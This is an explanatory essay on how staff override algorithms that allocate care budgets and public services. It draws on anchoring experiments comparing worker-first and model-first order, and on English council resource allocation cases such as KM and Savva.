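# Staff overrides of algorithms that allocate care, services and budgets, and whether corrections improve the model

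## What an override is and how it could reach the model

Public bodies and firms often use allocation models to suggest how much of a resource each case should get. An allocation model is a formula, rule set or trained model that turns facts about a case into a budget, a need level or a priority. The resource may be hours of home care, disability funding, caseworkers' attention, donor livers or a shop's stock. An override is an authorised worker's decision to set an outcome different from the model's.

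Many of these models are simple. Osman, Paul and Weil (2025) found in *Calculated Need* that every US state uses automated tools to help decide who may get home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They count tables, spreadsheets and decision trees (chains of simple questions) among those tools. Other models are statistical. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) describes some that predict a person's risk of chronic homelessness, so that agencies can decide whom to house first. Both kinds can be retrained, which means refitting the model, or revising its rules or weights, using newer records.

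An override can correct the decision in an individual case. It can also supply evidence for improving the model, so that later workers don't have to make the same correction. For that to happen, someone has to record the override, someone has to read the record, and the override has to correct the model rather than something else.

### An invented case

Mrs Allen, who is 83 and lives alone, has asked her council for help. A social worker visits and fills in an assessment form, and the model suggests 12 hours of home care a week based on the answers. The worker judges that she should have 20. The team manager, who is responsible for the budget, grants 18.

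Suppose the worker had two reasons for raising the 12 hours to 20. Mrs Allen wakes confused most nights and has fallen twice on the way to the bathroom, but the form has no question about nights, so the worker added 5 hours. The worker added another 3 to get her to church and a lunch club, which the model's designers deliberately allowed no hours for. The manager doesn't dispute either addition but takes off 2 hours because the team has overspent. The total is 12 + 5 + 3 − 2 = 18, but if the file records only the 12 and the 18, nobody can later work out the separate adjustments.

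### Who goes first, and what the file keeps

In model-first order, the worker sees the model's suggestion before deciding. Mrs Allen's file then holds the model's 12 and the 18, and the worker's 20 is recorded only if the form has a box for it. Even a recorded 20 would be an imperfect measure of the worker's own opinion because of anchoring, the tendency to give a number closer to one already seen, which experimenters have measured. A worker who would have written 20 without seeing a suggestion might write 16 after seeing the model's 12.

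In worker-first order, the worker records a budget or need level before seeing the model's suggestion. The file can then hold all three numbers, and the model's 12 can't influence the worker's 20. This takes more work, since the worker has to reach a figure even in the many cases where the model's would have been good enough. Some agencies get part of the benefit by withholding information from staff. A tax official interviewed for *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018) kept individual risk profiles from the auditors "in case they investigate according to them". The fraud those auditors found was used in later models, so the official had reason to fear a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the records used to build its next version.

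A binding output is a model result that staff must accept, unlike an advisory one. In this case, the file contains only the figure 12 unless Mrs Allen complains. The override rate, the share of cases in which the final decision differs from the model's suggestion, is always zero, because staff cannot change the result.

A low override rate under an advisory model is not much easier to interpret. In interviews for *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), county staff in homeless services said they had ways to get a person prioritised differently but were discouraged from using them. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed period and should use one only when the gain exceeds the value of keeping it for later. With one override left and two decisions to go, that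 value is the average gain from overriding the last decision. If half of all cases offer no gain and the rest offer 6 hours on average, the threshold is 3 hours. The caseworker should then leave a 2-hour error uncorrected, and the file will look the same as if they had agreed with the model.

### Overrides, input edits and exception requests

An open override leaves two different numbers on file, which is at least a sign that the output was changed. An input edit can leave no such sign, because the worker changes the facts entered so that the model itself produces a different output. For example, Mrs Allen's worker could falsely report that she needs two carers to get out of bed. The model would then return 18, everyone would accept it, and the file would show no disagreement, although it would contain false information about her needs.

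Staff at a US child-welfare agency changed scores in this way on CANS, an assessment of children's needs and strengths that an algorithm used to set payments for foster parents. Many caseworkers interviewed for *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) felt that gaming the inputs was their only means of exercising discretion. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) calls this "repair work", meaning extra labour to make the algorithm serve the agency's clients, here by keeping foster placements going. But case managers also described pressure to raise scores from foster parents who regarded the $1,500 they were paid for their last child as their standard rate. An analyst who found a raised score years later could not tell whether it reflected a child's hidden need or a foster parent's bargaining over pay.

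Edits do less damage when the system keeps both versions. Australia's health department barred aged-care assessors from overriding its assessment tool, but from 29 June 2026 the officials who make the final decision could send an assessment back for amendment. Those officials can see the original result beside the revised one, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*.

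An exception request is a formal application to a review body for a result different from the model's. It is slow and tends to leave the fullest record. In Washington State, a tool called CARE sets the maximum hours of personal care, and the Washington Administrative Code allows more if the Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS) approves an exception. Under the department's October 2025 manual, a case manager enters the CARE hours, the extra hours requested, the clinical facts that distinguish the client from the majority, and the alternatives already explored. A headquarters committee then has seven business days to decide.

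Oregon divides the power to override by rank. Under the State of Oregon's *Oregon ACCESS Override Functions, Processes and Tiered Security Information* (2019), a case manager can approve hours up to the assessed maximum. A local manager can approve up to 73 exception hours per service period for basic activities such as bathing and 35 for tasks such as housekeeping. Larger new exceptions go to the central office. The form that supervisors use, the state's *Supervisor In-Home Hourly Exceptions Review Checklist*, has boxes for the allowed hours, the exception hours and the total. It also has a space for the case manager's own suggested figure, but only for cases where the case manager does not support the request, so the form does not always record the professional's independent judgement alongside the allowed hours and the total.

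### Three routes back to the model

An override can reach the model most directly through retraining. A label is the recorded answer that developers train a model to reproduce, such as an agreed budget or a later outcome. If the council refits its model on agreed budgets, Mrs Allen's record becomes a set of form answers with the label 18. But the form still has no question about nights. Suppose ten clients gave identical answers. Nine of them sleep soundly and got 12 hours, while Mrs Allen got 18. A model that fits averages will now suggest 12.6 hours for all ten. The sound sleepers each gain 36 minutes they do not need, and the next person in Mrs Allen's position still falls more than five hours short of what she got. Her correction hardly helps because the training data include her 18 hours but nothing about her nights. Some of the nine 12-hour labels may also exist only because staff accepted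 the model's own figure, a problem that can grow when a council retrains repeatedly.

Developers can instead use outcomes as labels, such as whether the client entered a nursing home within a year. But they can observe outcomes only under the decision staff actually took, which is known as the selective labels problem. Mrs Allen got 18 hours and is still at home. Nobody can check whether 12 would have been enough or whether she would have broken a hip.

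Bail is the standard example, because a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if a judge releases them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) states this in symbols. Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded facts, and D = 1 the human decision that allows the outcome to appear. Developers want P(Y | X), the chance of the outcome given the facts, but they estimate P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance among people someone had already selected. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) addresses a further difficulty, that the decision itself can change the outcome. If 18 hours of care keep people like Mrs Allen at home, a model fitted to outcomes will rate them as low risk, and a council that gives low-risk people fewer hours would then cut the care that had kept them safe.

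Statisticians have partial remedies. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use differences between decision-makers. A stricter worker might have left a client like Mrs Allen on 12 hours, and comparing the two clients is informative if clients are assigned to workers almost at random. They also consider the conditions for an exact answer too strong. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases where the decision-maker acts on information missing from the data. The method can then narrow the range of possible answers but can't give an exact one. This applies to Mrs Allen, because her worker took account of her nights, which the data didn't include.

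A written reason can reveal a fault that the numbers don't show. If a worker notes "up four times a night, form does not ask", a designer can add the missing question from that one note, without waiting for a year of outcomes. This depends on people writing such notes. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that staff at two Saudi hospitals selected no reason for 37.7% of the medication alerts they overrode and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. They typed free text for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) could find the Mayo Clinic's most ignored alerts by counting overrides, but had to ask panels of staff why people ignored them.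 Written reasons can also be lost. In Oregon's system, the box for explaining a change in an assessment's status keeps no copy of earlier text once somebody types over it.

Officials can also act on a pattern across requests. If a fifth of all exception requests in Mrs Allen's council concern nights, the council can rewrite its rules to allow for nights, whatever the merits of any single request. A commentary in Aged Care Insite proposes something similar for Australia, letting assessors override the algorithm and then using system-level data to refine it. But recording the requests does not guarantee that anybody will count them. In an example from the Washington DSHS manual, CARE gives a client 158 hours in 2022 and the committee approves 100 more. In 2023 CARE gives 158 again, and the case manager has to make a new request for extra hours.

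### Disagreements about fact, value and money

Only some corrections show that a model is wrong. The 5 hours added for Mrs Allen's nights reflect a disagreement about fact, because the model lacked information that would have led its own designers to want a higher figure. The 3 hours added for church and the lunch club reflect a disagreement about value, meaning what a person should get, and no further data on Mrs Allen would settle it. The 2 hours that the manager took off concern money.

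The 18 in the file is therefore a strange training target. The right answer was 17 by the designers' standard and 20 by the worker's. Eighteen is right only for a team that has overspent this year, and a model fitted to it would let this year's overspend affect next year's suggestions.

Real overrides also mix the three. Pokharel and colleagues base their theory on a disagreement about value: policy gives a scarce place to the most vulnerable household, while the caseworker may prefer the household that would benefit most. A caseworker who overrides for that reason has not found a mistake in the vulnerability ranking. Their data suggest that capacity, which is closely related to money, also matters. The data cover homeless placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers relied on judgement rather than a scoring tool. Pokharel and colleagues reconstructed the caseworkers' usual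 practice with a small decision tree and counted departures from it as overrides. When the number of households leaving transitional housing in the previous week was one standard deviation higher, the odds that caseworkers would hold back a household they would usually have placed there were 19% lower. A model trained on those placements would therefore reflect the supply of beds as well as the needs of households. The records also can't be used to separate good departures from bad ones, because the gain from each is unobserved.

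Sometimes the model already reflects budget limits. Osman and colleagues, who write for the advocacy group Upturn, argue that states' home-care tools are political and budgetary instruments for controlling access. If they are right, a suggestion of 12 hours may be low because someone designed the formula to keep it low. Decisions about exceptions can also mix cost with need. Washington's committee must consider "overall economy" together with the client's welfare, so its refusal of an exception is weak evidence that CARE measured the need correctly.

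### Four questions to ask of any scheme

How far a correction can travel in a given service depends on the answers to four questions.

1. What may staff change? They may have power over the output, over the inputs only, or over nothing without a committee's consent.
2. How often do they change it, and how well? The override rate covers frequency. Quality needs some outside yardstick, such as a later outcome or a second expert's view, and selective labels weaken the first of those.
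3. What goes into the record? For Mrs Allen the useful entries would be the 12, the 20, the 18, and a line each about the nights, the outings and the overspend.
4. Does the record ever alter the model? A convincing yes names the change, such as a new question on the form, a different weight or a refitted version, and traces it to corrections that staff had made.

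## Experiments in which people answer before seeing the model

When the worker answers first, Mrs Allen's social worker enters 20 hours, and the system locks that entry before showing the model's figure of 12. The worker can then keep 20 as the final figure or choose another, and the system stores the final figure with the first entry and the model's figure.

Answering first protects the worker's initial figure from anchoring, and it also makes the worker think the case through to produce that figure. Many public systems require less of the worker. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) describe the usual sequence, in which the system gives its assessment and an official clicks to confirm or modify it without stating a judgement of their own.

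The protection covers only the first entry. When the worker decides whether to revise it, the 12 is in plain view.

### Measuring the pull of a suggestion

Researchers measure how far a suggestion moves people with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (model's suggestion − first answer)

Suppose Mrs Allen's worker first answers 20, then sees the model's figure of 12 and revises the answer to 16. The weight is (16 − 20) ÷ (12 − 20), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the worker ignored the model and 1 if the worker adopted its figure.

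In model-first order the file would hold only the 12 and the 16, and nobody could work out the ratio. The 16 might come from a worker who believed in 20 and moved halfway. It might equally come from a worker who thought 16 was right all along and paid the model no attention. Anyone using the file to correct the model would want to know which, because the first worker thought the model was 8 hours out and the second thought it was 4. (Whether first entries make better labels for retraining is a separate matter, taken up later.)

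A model's suggestion can strongly influence even specialists. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) compared pathology experts' independent estimates with the estimates they gave with AI help, and found that they gave the AI's estimate an average weight of 0.51. The influence was stronger under time pressure. Averaging two independent estimates often beats either one, so a weight of 0.5 isn't a mistake in itself. But a final figure on its own may reflect the model about as much as the expert.

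### A wrong suggestion, before or after the verdict

Agudo and colleagues compared the two orders in an online experiment. They asked 150 adults in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness testimony. A fictitious AI rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high or low. It was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. One group saw the AI's rating, confirmed or modified it, and then gave their own judgement with the rating no longer on the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first and then confirmed or modified the AI's rating.

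In the third case, 49 of the 74 people (66%) who judged before seeing the wrong rating reached the verdict that the testimony supported, compared with 28 of the 76 (37%) who saw the rating first.

When the people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong rating too, the number giving the right answer fell from 49 to 32. Only 10 accepted the AI's rating, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. The AI-first group did about as badly when confirming or modifying the rating, with 26 of 76 correct, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

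In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers judged nine cases, three of which had wrong AI ratings, and gave their own judgements on a 0–100 scale. When the testimony pointed to innocence, those who judged first put guilt at 18 on average, against 28 for those who had already seen the wrong rating. When it pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 for those who judged first and 71 for the others. The wrong rating therefore shifted judgements by about ten points. Once both groups had seen the AI's rating, they again performed about equally well, with 31% of those who had judged first and 30% of the others getting all three wrongly rated cases right.

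In the first experiment, correct ratings helped the AI-first group. In that group, 63% got both of the other cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. This advantage disappeared in the second experiment. Agudo and colleagues conclude that wrong advice may hurt more than correct advice helps. The second experiment can't settle this, because they had removed the ambiguous testimony, so correct advice could add little.

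### Small gains in the final answer

In the largest of the experiments, having people answer before seeing the model worked modestly better. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 1,156 online volunteers in the US to estimate the risk that defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Another 732 estimated the risk that borrowers would fail to repay loans. Each person read 40 profiles of real people whose outcomes were on record, so the profiles included only defendants whom a court had released and applicants who had received a loan.

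Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a 30% risk to a borrower who then repays scores 1 − 0.3², or 0.91. The average scores were:

| What people saw | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No model at all | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's estimate shown with the case | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Worker-first order: first answer | 0.772 | 0.799 |
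| Worker-first order: final answer | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People's final answers were most accurate in worker-first order, out of the six conditions tested, but they beat the ordinary display by only about 0.01. They were still less accurate than the model alone, so on average people lost accuracy by departing from it. This is weaker evidence against overrides than it looks, because the volunteers read the same facts that the model used, plus the defendants' race and gender. None of them had the kind of knowledge a worker gains from a visit, such as that Mrs Allen falls at night.

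More surprisingly, first answers in worker-first order scored clearly higher than answers from people who never saw a model, although neither group had seen the model's estimate for that case. Green and Chen think the volunteers were learning from the model's estimates on earlier cases. In the loan version, first answers improved sharply after a single case. This helps accuracy, but it also means that a first answer recorded after 39 earlier suggestions isn't independent of the model.

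Having people answer before seeing the model's estimate also reduced a racial disparity. People who saw the estimate with the case departed from it in a harsher direction for Black defendants than for white defendants, by 2.3 percentage points. The gap was 0.6 points when people answered first.

But people who answered first did not become better at spotting the model's errors. They relied on its good predictions no more than on its bad ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by reanalysing an experiment on risk prediction. Answering first can improve how much people rely on an AI overall without helping them tell when its judgement is better than theirs. For overrides, telling these cases apart matters more than the overall level of reliance, because a worker who moves less towards every suggestion will turn down good ones along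 with bad ones.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), often cited in favour of answering first, tested it alongside two other designs. The study asked 199 online volunteers to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient a quarter of the time. Some volunteers answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds. The results combine these three groups, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first. When the AI was wrong, the combined group found the right ingredient 27% of the time, against 8% for people who saw the suggestion at once and 49% for people with no AI. Across all questions, whether the AI was right or wrong, the combined group did about as well as people who saw the suggestion at once (57% against 56%).

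Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference among the three designs. A half-minute delay may therefore protect people about as well as a recorded first answer, though it leaves no record of their initial judgment. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with consumers, an AI summary also had less influence on people's ratings when they saw it after other users' reviews than before. The reviews had the same influence in either position. An agency could start reducing anchoring by showing staff the case notes before the score, but it would still have to ask them for an answer to know what they think.

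### Radiologists who kept their first answer

Not every experiment with online volunteers, who have no professional habits to rely on, has found an effect. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) mention an earlier study by their lead author, with a similar design and lay participants, that detected neither anchoring nor any difference in performance between the two orders. Their own study tested 19 veterinary radiologists at a pet healthcare company.

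Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the flags along with the image. The other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the flags and could then revise it. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had marked it.

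When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the AI's result first marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The difference was almost entirely in findings that did not need immediate care (76% against 65%). For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%, which suggests that radiologists look more carefully when the stakes are higher.

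The AI flagged only findings that scored above 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold had nearly the same AI scores, so comparing them gave a finer test of the flag's effect. AI-first radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. The answer-first group marked 25% and 40%. Some of the rise reflects real differences between the findings, since it appears in both groups, but the flag itself seems to have added a good deal in the AI-first group.

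The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the flags. That is about 5% of the cases where their first answer and the AI disagreed, a far smaller response than the pathologists' weight of 0.51. But the tasks differ, because a pathologist giving a number can move halfway towards the AI, while a radiologist marking a finding as present or absent can only keep the answer or reverse it.

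By the panel's standard, the answer-first radiologists' firmness was justified in about a third of their disagreements with the AI. The panel agreed with the AI on 94% of findings and with the radiologists on 90%. The AI and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about 11%. Each finding is either present or absent, so exactly one side was right in every disagreement. To finish four points ahead, the AI must have been right on roughly 7.5 of those 11 points and the radiologists on 3.5.

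The same calculation for the AI-first group gives about 9 points of disagreement, with the radiologists again right on about a third. Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer overrode it more often, and their overrides were about as likely to be right. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded and the panel was often divided. The study was also small, and the radiologists didn't have the animals' histories, which might have justified some of their overrides.

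### Child-welfare teams that guessed the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of a public agency where workers answer before seeing the model's score. It analyses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. In these meetings, teams of caseworkers read the reports and recommend either an investigation or no further action.

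The county had randomly assigned some teams to use a new model. The model used 460 facts from child-welfare and benefit records to score each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of removal from home within two years. A score of 20 meant a 35% chance of removal. The county told the teams to discuss the report and reach an assessment before opening the score, then take the score into account in their final decision.

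The researchers found two cases in which a high score changed what a team did. In one, a team that had planned to close a report of physical abuse saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some unexplained cuts. In the other, a team had planned to take no further action on a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed merging the report with it. Both teams moved towards more intervention. We can't calculate a rate from these cases because the 207 reports include some that teams discussed without a score.

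Across the transcripts, scores had no significant association with decisions. Teams welcomed a score that matched their view and were indifferent to one in the middle of the range. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained why they thought the model was wrong.

The order may not be the cause of this. Every team discussed the case before seeing the score, so no group saw the score first. The model was also new, and the caseworkers knew little about how it worked. In addition, they had to decide whether this week's report deserved an investigation, whereas the score predicted removal over two years without using anything in the report.

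Some teams made a game of guessing the score before seeing it. In one exchange, a caseworker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8."

Caseworkers who disagreed with the model thought it relied too heavily on a family's past, gave too much weight to factors such as alcohol, and missed context such as help the family was already getting. The complaint about the past had a basis, since the model left out the current report. But some explanations were mistaken, and a designer who acted on all of them would try to fix faults that didn't exist. For example, one caseworker attributed a low score to the family having only a drink-driving charge in its history, but the model did not use parents' criminal records.

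Researchers had to use video recordings to collect these reasons. Eiermann and colleagues note that the county has since updated the model, but they don't link the update to anything the teams said.

### What a first answer costs

Answering before seeing the model might take longer. In the radiologists' experiment, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individuals varied so much that a study of 19 people could easily have missed a difference. A radiologist has to read the X-ray anyway, so recording a first diagnosis adds little work. Mrs Allen's worker, however, would have to turn a description of her days and nights into a number of hours, which is the job the council bought the model to do.

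Radiologists who answered first also felt that the AI sped them up less, rating it 2.5 on a seven-point scale, against 4.2 in the group that saw the AI's advice first. They called the advice useful for 17% of images, against 36%, though with so few people that difference could be chance. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the second step feels like an interruption because it makes people return to a task they have just finished.

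People who have already answered also turn down good advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used simulated medical emergencies in which participants could answer before or after a recommendation appeared. When participants had already chosen a wrong answer and then saw the correct recommendation, they kept their answer in 51 cases and switched to the right one in only 15. Participants chose when to answer, so those who answered early may simply have been surer of themselves. Keeping the first answer helped when the recommendation was wrong. Of the participants who had already answered correctly, 29 kept their answer and only two switched to an incorrect one.

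Another drawback of answering first is that radiologists were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they saw something the AI had not flagged. Answer-first radiologists wanted one 6% of the time, compared with 11% for AI-first radiologists. For critical findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. Disagreeing with the AI seems to have made the AI-first group hesitate, while the answer-first group had already made up their minds. Agudo and colleagues propose sending disagreements between person and AI to a third party, such as an auditor or a committee. That would help in these cases, but it would take up another person's time.

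The benefits may not reach all staff equally either. Buçinca and colleagues asked their volunteers how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the three slower designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy it. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, not a significant change. In an agency, this could mean that some workers enter a first answer without considering it, just to reach the next screen.

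The drawback that most affects the record is that staff may come to treat the first entry as a formality. Green and Chen's volunteers picked up the model's tendencies within a few dozen cases, and the Colorado caseworkers tried to predict their own model's score for fun. Staff who have used a model for years may know roughly what it will produce. If managers question departures from the model's figure, it is easiest for staff to enter the figure they expect from the model and then agree with it. One Colorado team worried that a supervisor would reverse their decision "because of the score". None of these studies found anyone entering a guess in place of an opinion, but none was designed to detect it.

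An agency would struggle to detect the problem from its own data, because first entries that drift towards the model's figures could mean that staff are either copying the model or learning from it. Green and Chen could tell that their volunteers were improving because they knew who had repaid their loans, but there is no correct answer to check Mrs Allen's hours against. Asking for first entries in only a random sample of cases would be a partial safeguard. It would save time and give staff less reason to treat the entry as a routine click, but it would not undo what they had already learned from the model.

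### From risk scores to care budgets

No one in these experiments had to set a care budget. In the closest, Green and Chen's loan task, people estimated the chance of default rather than an amount of money. The clearest evidence that seeing a suggestion first changes people's judgement comes from lay volunteers. Experiments with practitioners mostly show how firmly they hold to a first answer in yes-or-no decisions about findings and investigations.

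Because a budget is a number, staff can compromise between their own figure and the model's. The pathologists moved halfway on average, and many of Agudo's volunteers switched to "medium" when the AI contradicted them. Social workers would probably do something similar and change a 20 to a 16, where a radiologist would have kept the original answer. If so, the first entry would be more useful in budget-setting than in radiology, because the final figure would show less of what the worker thought.

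Interviews suggest that it would be hard to get a figure that no algorithm has influenced. *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 13 people in UK social work, including frontline staff, policy specialists and academics, but no experiment. All 13 opposed using algorithms to support decisions about people's care. One anonymous interviewee said that councils' case-management systems already calculate an indicative budget from the answers in a social worker's assessment, but did not know where the formulas came from or how they weighted the answers.

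A frontline social worker told Wassall and colleagues that managers change assessments when they authorise them, adding words so that they read well. A worker's first entry would need protection from these edits too, or the file would preserve the manager's version of the worker's opinion. The timing would also need care. In a system that calculates the budget from the assessment, the worker would have to name a figure after the last question on the form and before the result appears. By then, the worker would have spent an hour or more describing Mrs Allen in the model's categories.

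## English councils: an indicative care budget that social workers adjust

Many English councils use an allocation model, called a resource allocation system (RAS), much like the one in Mrs Allen's case. It produces an indicative budget, which is a first estimate in pounds of what a person's care will cost. Staff then plan the care in detail, and the council agrees a personal budget that may be higher or lower. The model's figure is advisory, unlike some Australian care budgets, which staff may not change.

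The charity In Control pioneered personal budgets so that disabled and older people could decide how to spend the money for their care, instead of receiving services chosen by the council. A person can take the budget as cash, known as a direct payment, or leave the council to spend it. Either way, they need to know roughly how much it will be before they can plan.

### From answers to pounds

*Indicative and agreed personal budgets for older people* (Burke and Hancock, 2022) describes one council's system in detail. Its questionnaire covers everyday tasks such as washing, preparing meals and getting out. For most tasks, the answer options are that the person can manage alone, has enough help from family or friends, or needs support from elsewhere. The form also records how often they need help.

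The answers can score up to 423 points, including 182 for personal care and 94 for nutrition. In January 2019 each point was worth £147.11 a year, so 100 points produced an indicative budget of £14,711, or about £283 a week. The council capped indicative budgets at £26,000, but some people's were higher, and Burke and Hancock could not establish why.

Unlike Mrs Allen's form, this one has a question about nights. But the question is whether someone must be present all night, which is poorly suited to a person who needs a few minutes' help twice a night.

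Next, the council and the person write a support plan, which lists the services the person will use. The agreed budget is based on that plan.

In a 2012 survey cited by Burke and Hancock, 59% of the 138 councils that replied used a points system, 13% used FACE, a commercial tool built on a statistical model of needs and costs, and 28% used other methods. These included the "ready reckoner", which the book chapter *Resource allocation systems* (2014) describes as a simplified RAS. Staff estimate the weekly hours a person needs, and the tool multiplies them by an assumed hourly cost.

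### Where the price of a point comes from

Councils base the value of a point on what they already spend. Cambridgeshire's method became public through a legal challenge, *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (UK Supreme Court, 2012). The council took 260 people who received direct payments, listed the needs that each payment covered, and attributed part of the payment to each need. In the resulting table, one point was worth £455 a year and the maximum of 55 points was worth £61,000. The maximum works out at about £1,109 a point, so the value of each extra point must rise somewhere along the scale.

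Kensington and Chelsea also used a curve based on the existing distribution of care packages instead of a fixed price. A simple way to build such a curve is to rank clients by points and packages by cost, then match the ranks. Someone with more points than 80% of clients would get an indicative budget higher than 80% of existing packages.

Fitting a table this way preserves the overall pattern of past spending but not each person's share of it. The Small Places (2011), a blog by the legal researcher Lucy Series, reproduces a chart from In Control's guidance comparing existing packages with the new, smoothed budgets. In the chart, some people gain and others lose a great deal. The smoothing removes most of what was specific to one person's package, as averaging did with Mrs Allen's extra hours.

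A council can later repeat the exercise with the budgets it has agreed since, so staff adjustments feed directly into the next table. FACE's developers have done something similar nationally. Solihull Council tells residents that the tool was refined over several years using the needs and support costs of thousands of people.

Routine updates can be much narrower. The council that Burke and Hancock studied revises its price per point every year using the prices of the care it commissions. This keeps the table in line with inflation but does not take staff adjustments into account.

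### KM's budget, figure by figure

KM was a 26-year-old man who was born without eyes. He also had learning difficulties and an autistic spectrum disorder, and he lived with his mother, brother and sister. He challenged Cambridgeshire's offer of £85,000 a year.

Lord Wilson, who gave the main judgment, set out four questions for a council to answer: what the person's needs are, whether it is necessary for the council to arrange services to meet them, which services and how much of each, and what those services would reasonably cost. The council may consider its resources when answering the second question, which determines which needs are eligible. It then has an absolute duty to meet the eligible needs, though it may choose a cheaper service that does so. The RAS provides only a starting point for answering the fourth question.

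KM scored 62 points, above the table's maximum of 55. Cambridgeshire had a second tool for such cases, the Upper Banding Calculator, which added money if a person needed a carer awake at night, two carers at once or a carer with specialist expertise.

| Annual figure | How it arose |
|---|---|
| £46,000 | What the table would have given if the council had allowed for reasonable help from KM's mother |
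| £61,000 | The table's maximum, assuming no unpaid help |
| £67,000 | The maximum plus £6,000 from the calculator, offered in May 2009 |
| £157,000 | An independent social worker's costing, December 2009 |
| £85,000 | The maximum plus £24,000 from the calculator, offered in January 2010 |
| £120,000 | What KM asked the court to award |

The figure rose from £67,000 to £85,000 because Cambridgeshire changed an input to the calculator. The independent social worker had included 14 hours of paid care every day, at £92,000 a year, along with £40,000 for activities and £19,000 for holidays. Cambridgeshire thought this plainly excessive but did not tell the family. Instead, it reran the calculator on the assumption that KM needed 14 hours of specialist care a day.

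The council had also kept his mother's questionnaire answers that the family would provide no unpaid help, which it did not believe either. It therefore arrived at £85,000 by entering two premises that its own staff rejected. If Cambridgeshire had later refitted its table using KM's record, it would have been fitting the table to a case that paired £85,000 with a situation it thought did not exist.

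KM lost the case. Lord Wilson held that a council could rationally use these tools if it cross-checked the result by costing the required services in reasonable detail and judging whether the indicative sum was "too high, too low or about right". Cambridgeshire should have given KM its own estimate of what his carers would cost. But the council had explained its offer in evidence during the litigation, and any errors had probably favoured KM, so Lord Wilson saw no point in ordering a fresh decision.

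### Savva and the duty to give reasons

The leading rule on explaining a budget comes from an earlier Court of Appeal case, *Savva, R (on the application of) v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea* (2010). Mrs Savva lived alone and was virtually housebound. In July 2009 she scored 16 points, which the resource allocation system (RAS) converted to £82.91 a week. A panel that also considered her social worker's assessment set the budget at £170.45. By November her health had worsened and she scored 22 points, or £112.21 a week, but the panel again set the budget at £170.45.

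The council later explained that the July budget had been too generous. The two records are a problem for anyone refitting the table, because they imply that six extra points are worth nothing and the council itself regarded the July figure as wrong.

Lord Justice Maurice Kay held that when a council turns a right to services into a sum of money, the recipient is entitled to know how it calculated the sum. For Mrs Savva, a list of the services, their assumed timings and the assumed hourly cost would have been enough. She already had the timings, which came to 11 hours 15 minutes a week, and lacked only the hourly rate, which works out at about £15.15. The panel must write or approve the reasons, though a council may offer to supply them on request.

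Such a list would also help a designer, because it separates a disagreement about hours from a difference in price. But it explains only the final figure, so a council can comply in full without recording why the panel set the budget £58 a week above the model's figure.

### What the Care Act requires

Both cases arose under older legislation. The *Care Act 2014* (2014) now defines a personal budget as a statement of what it costs the council to meet the person's needs and how much the person and the council must each pay. A formula's output therefore can't be the final budget unless it covers that cost.

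Under the government's *Care and support statutory guidance*, parts of which are out of date and under review, councils should share an indicative amount at the start of planning. A council that uses a resource allocation system (RAS) must still be able to explain its calculation accessibly, according to trix's practice manual *The Personal Budget*, and its method must be fair and robust. Under the guidance, a council may consider its finances when deciding how to meet eligible needs, but not when deciding whether to meet them, and it should not set arbitrary upper limits on cost.

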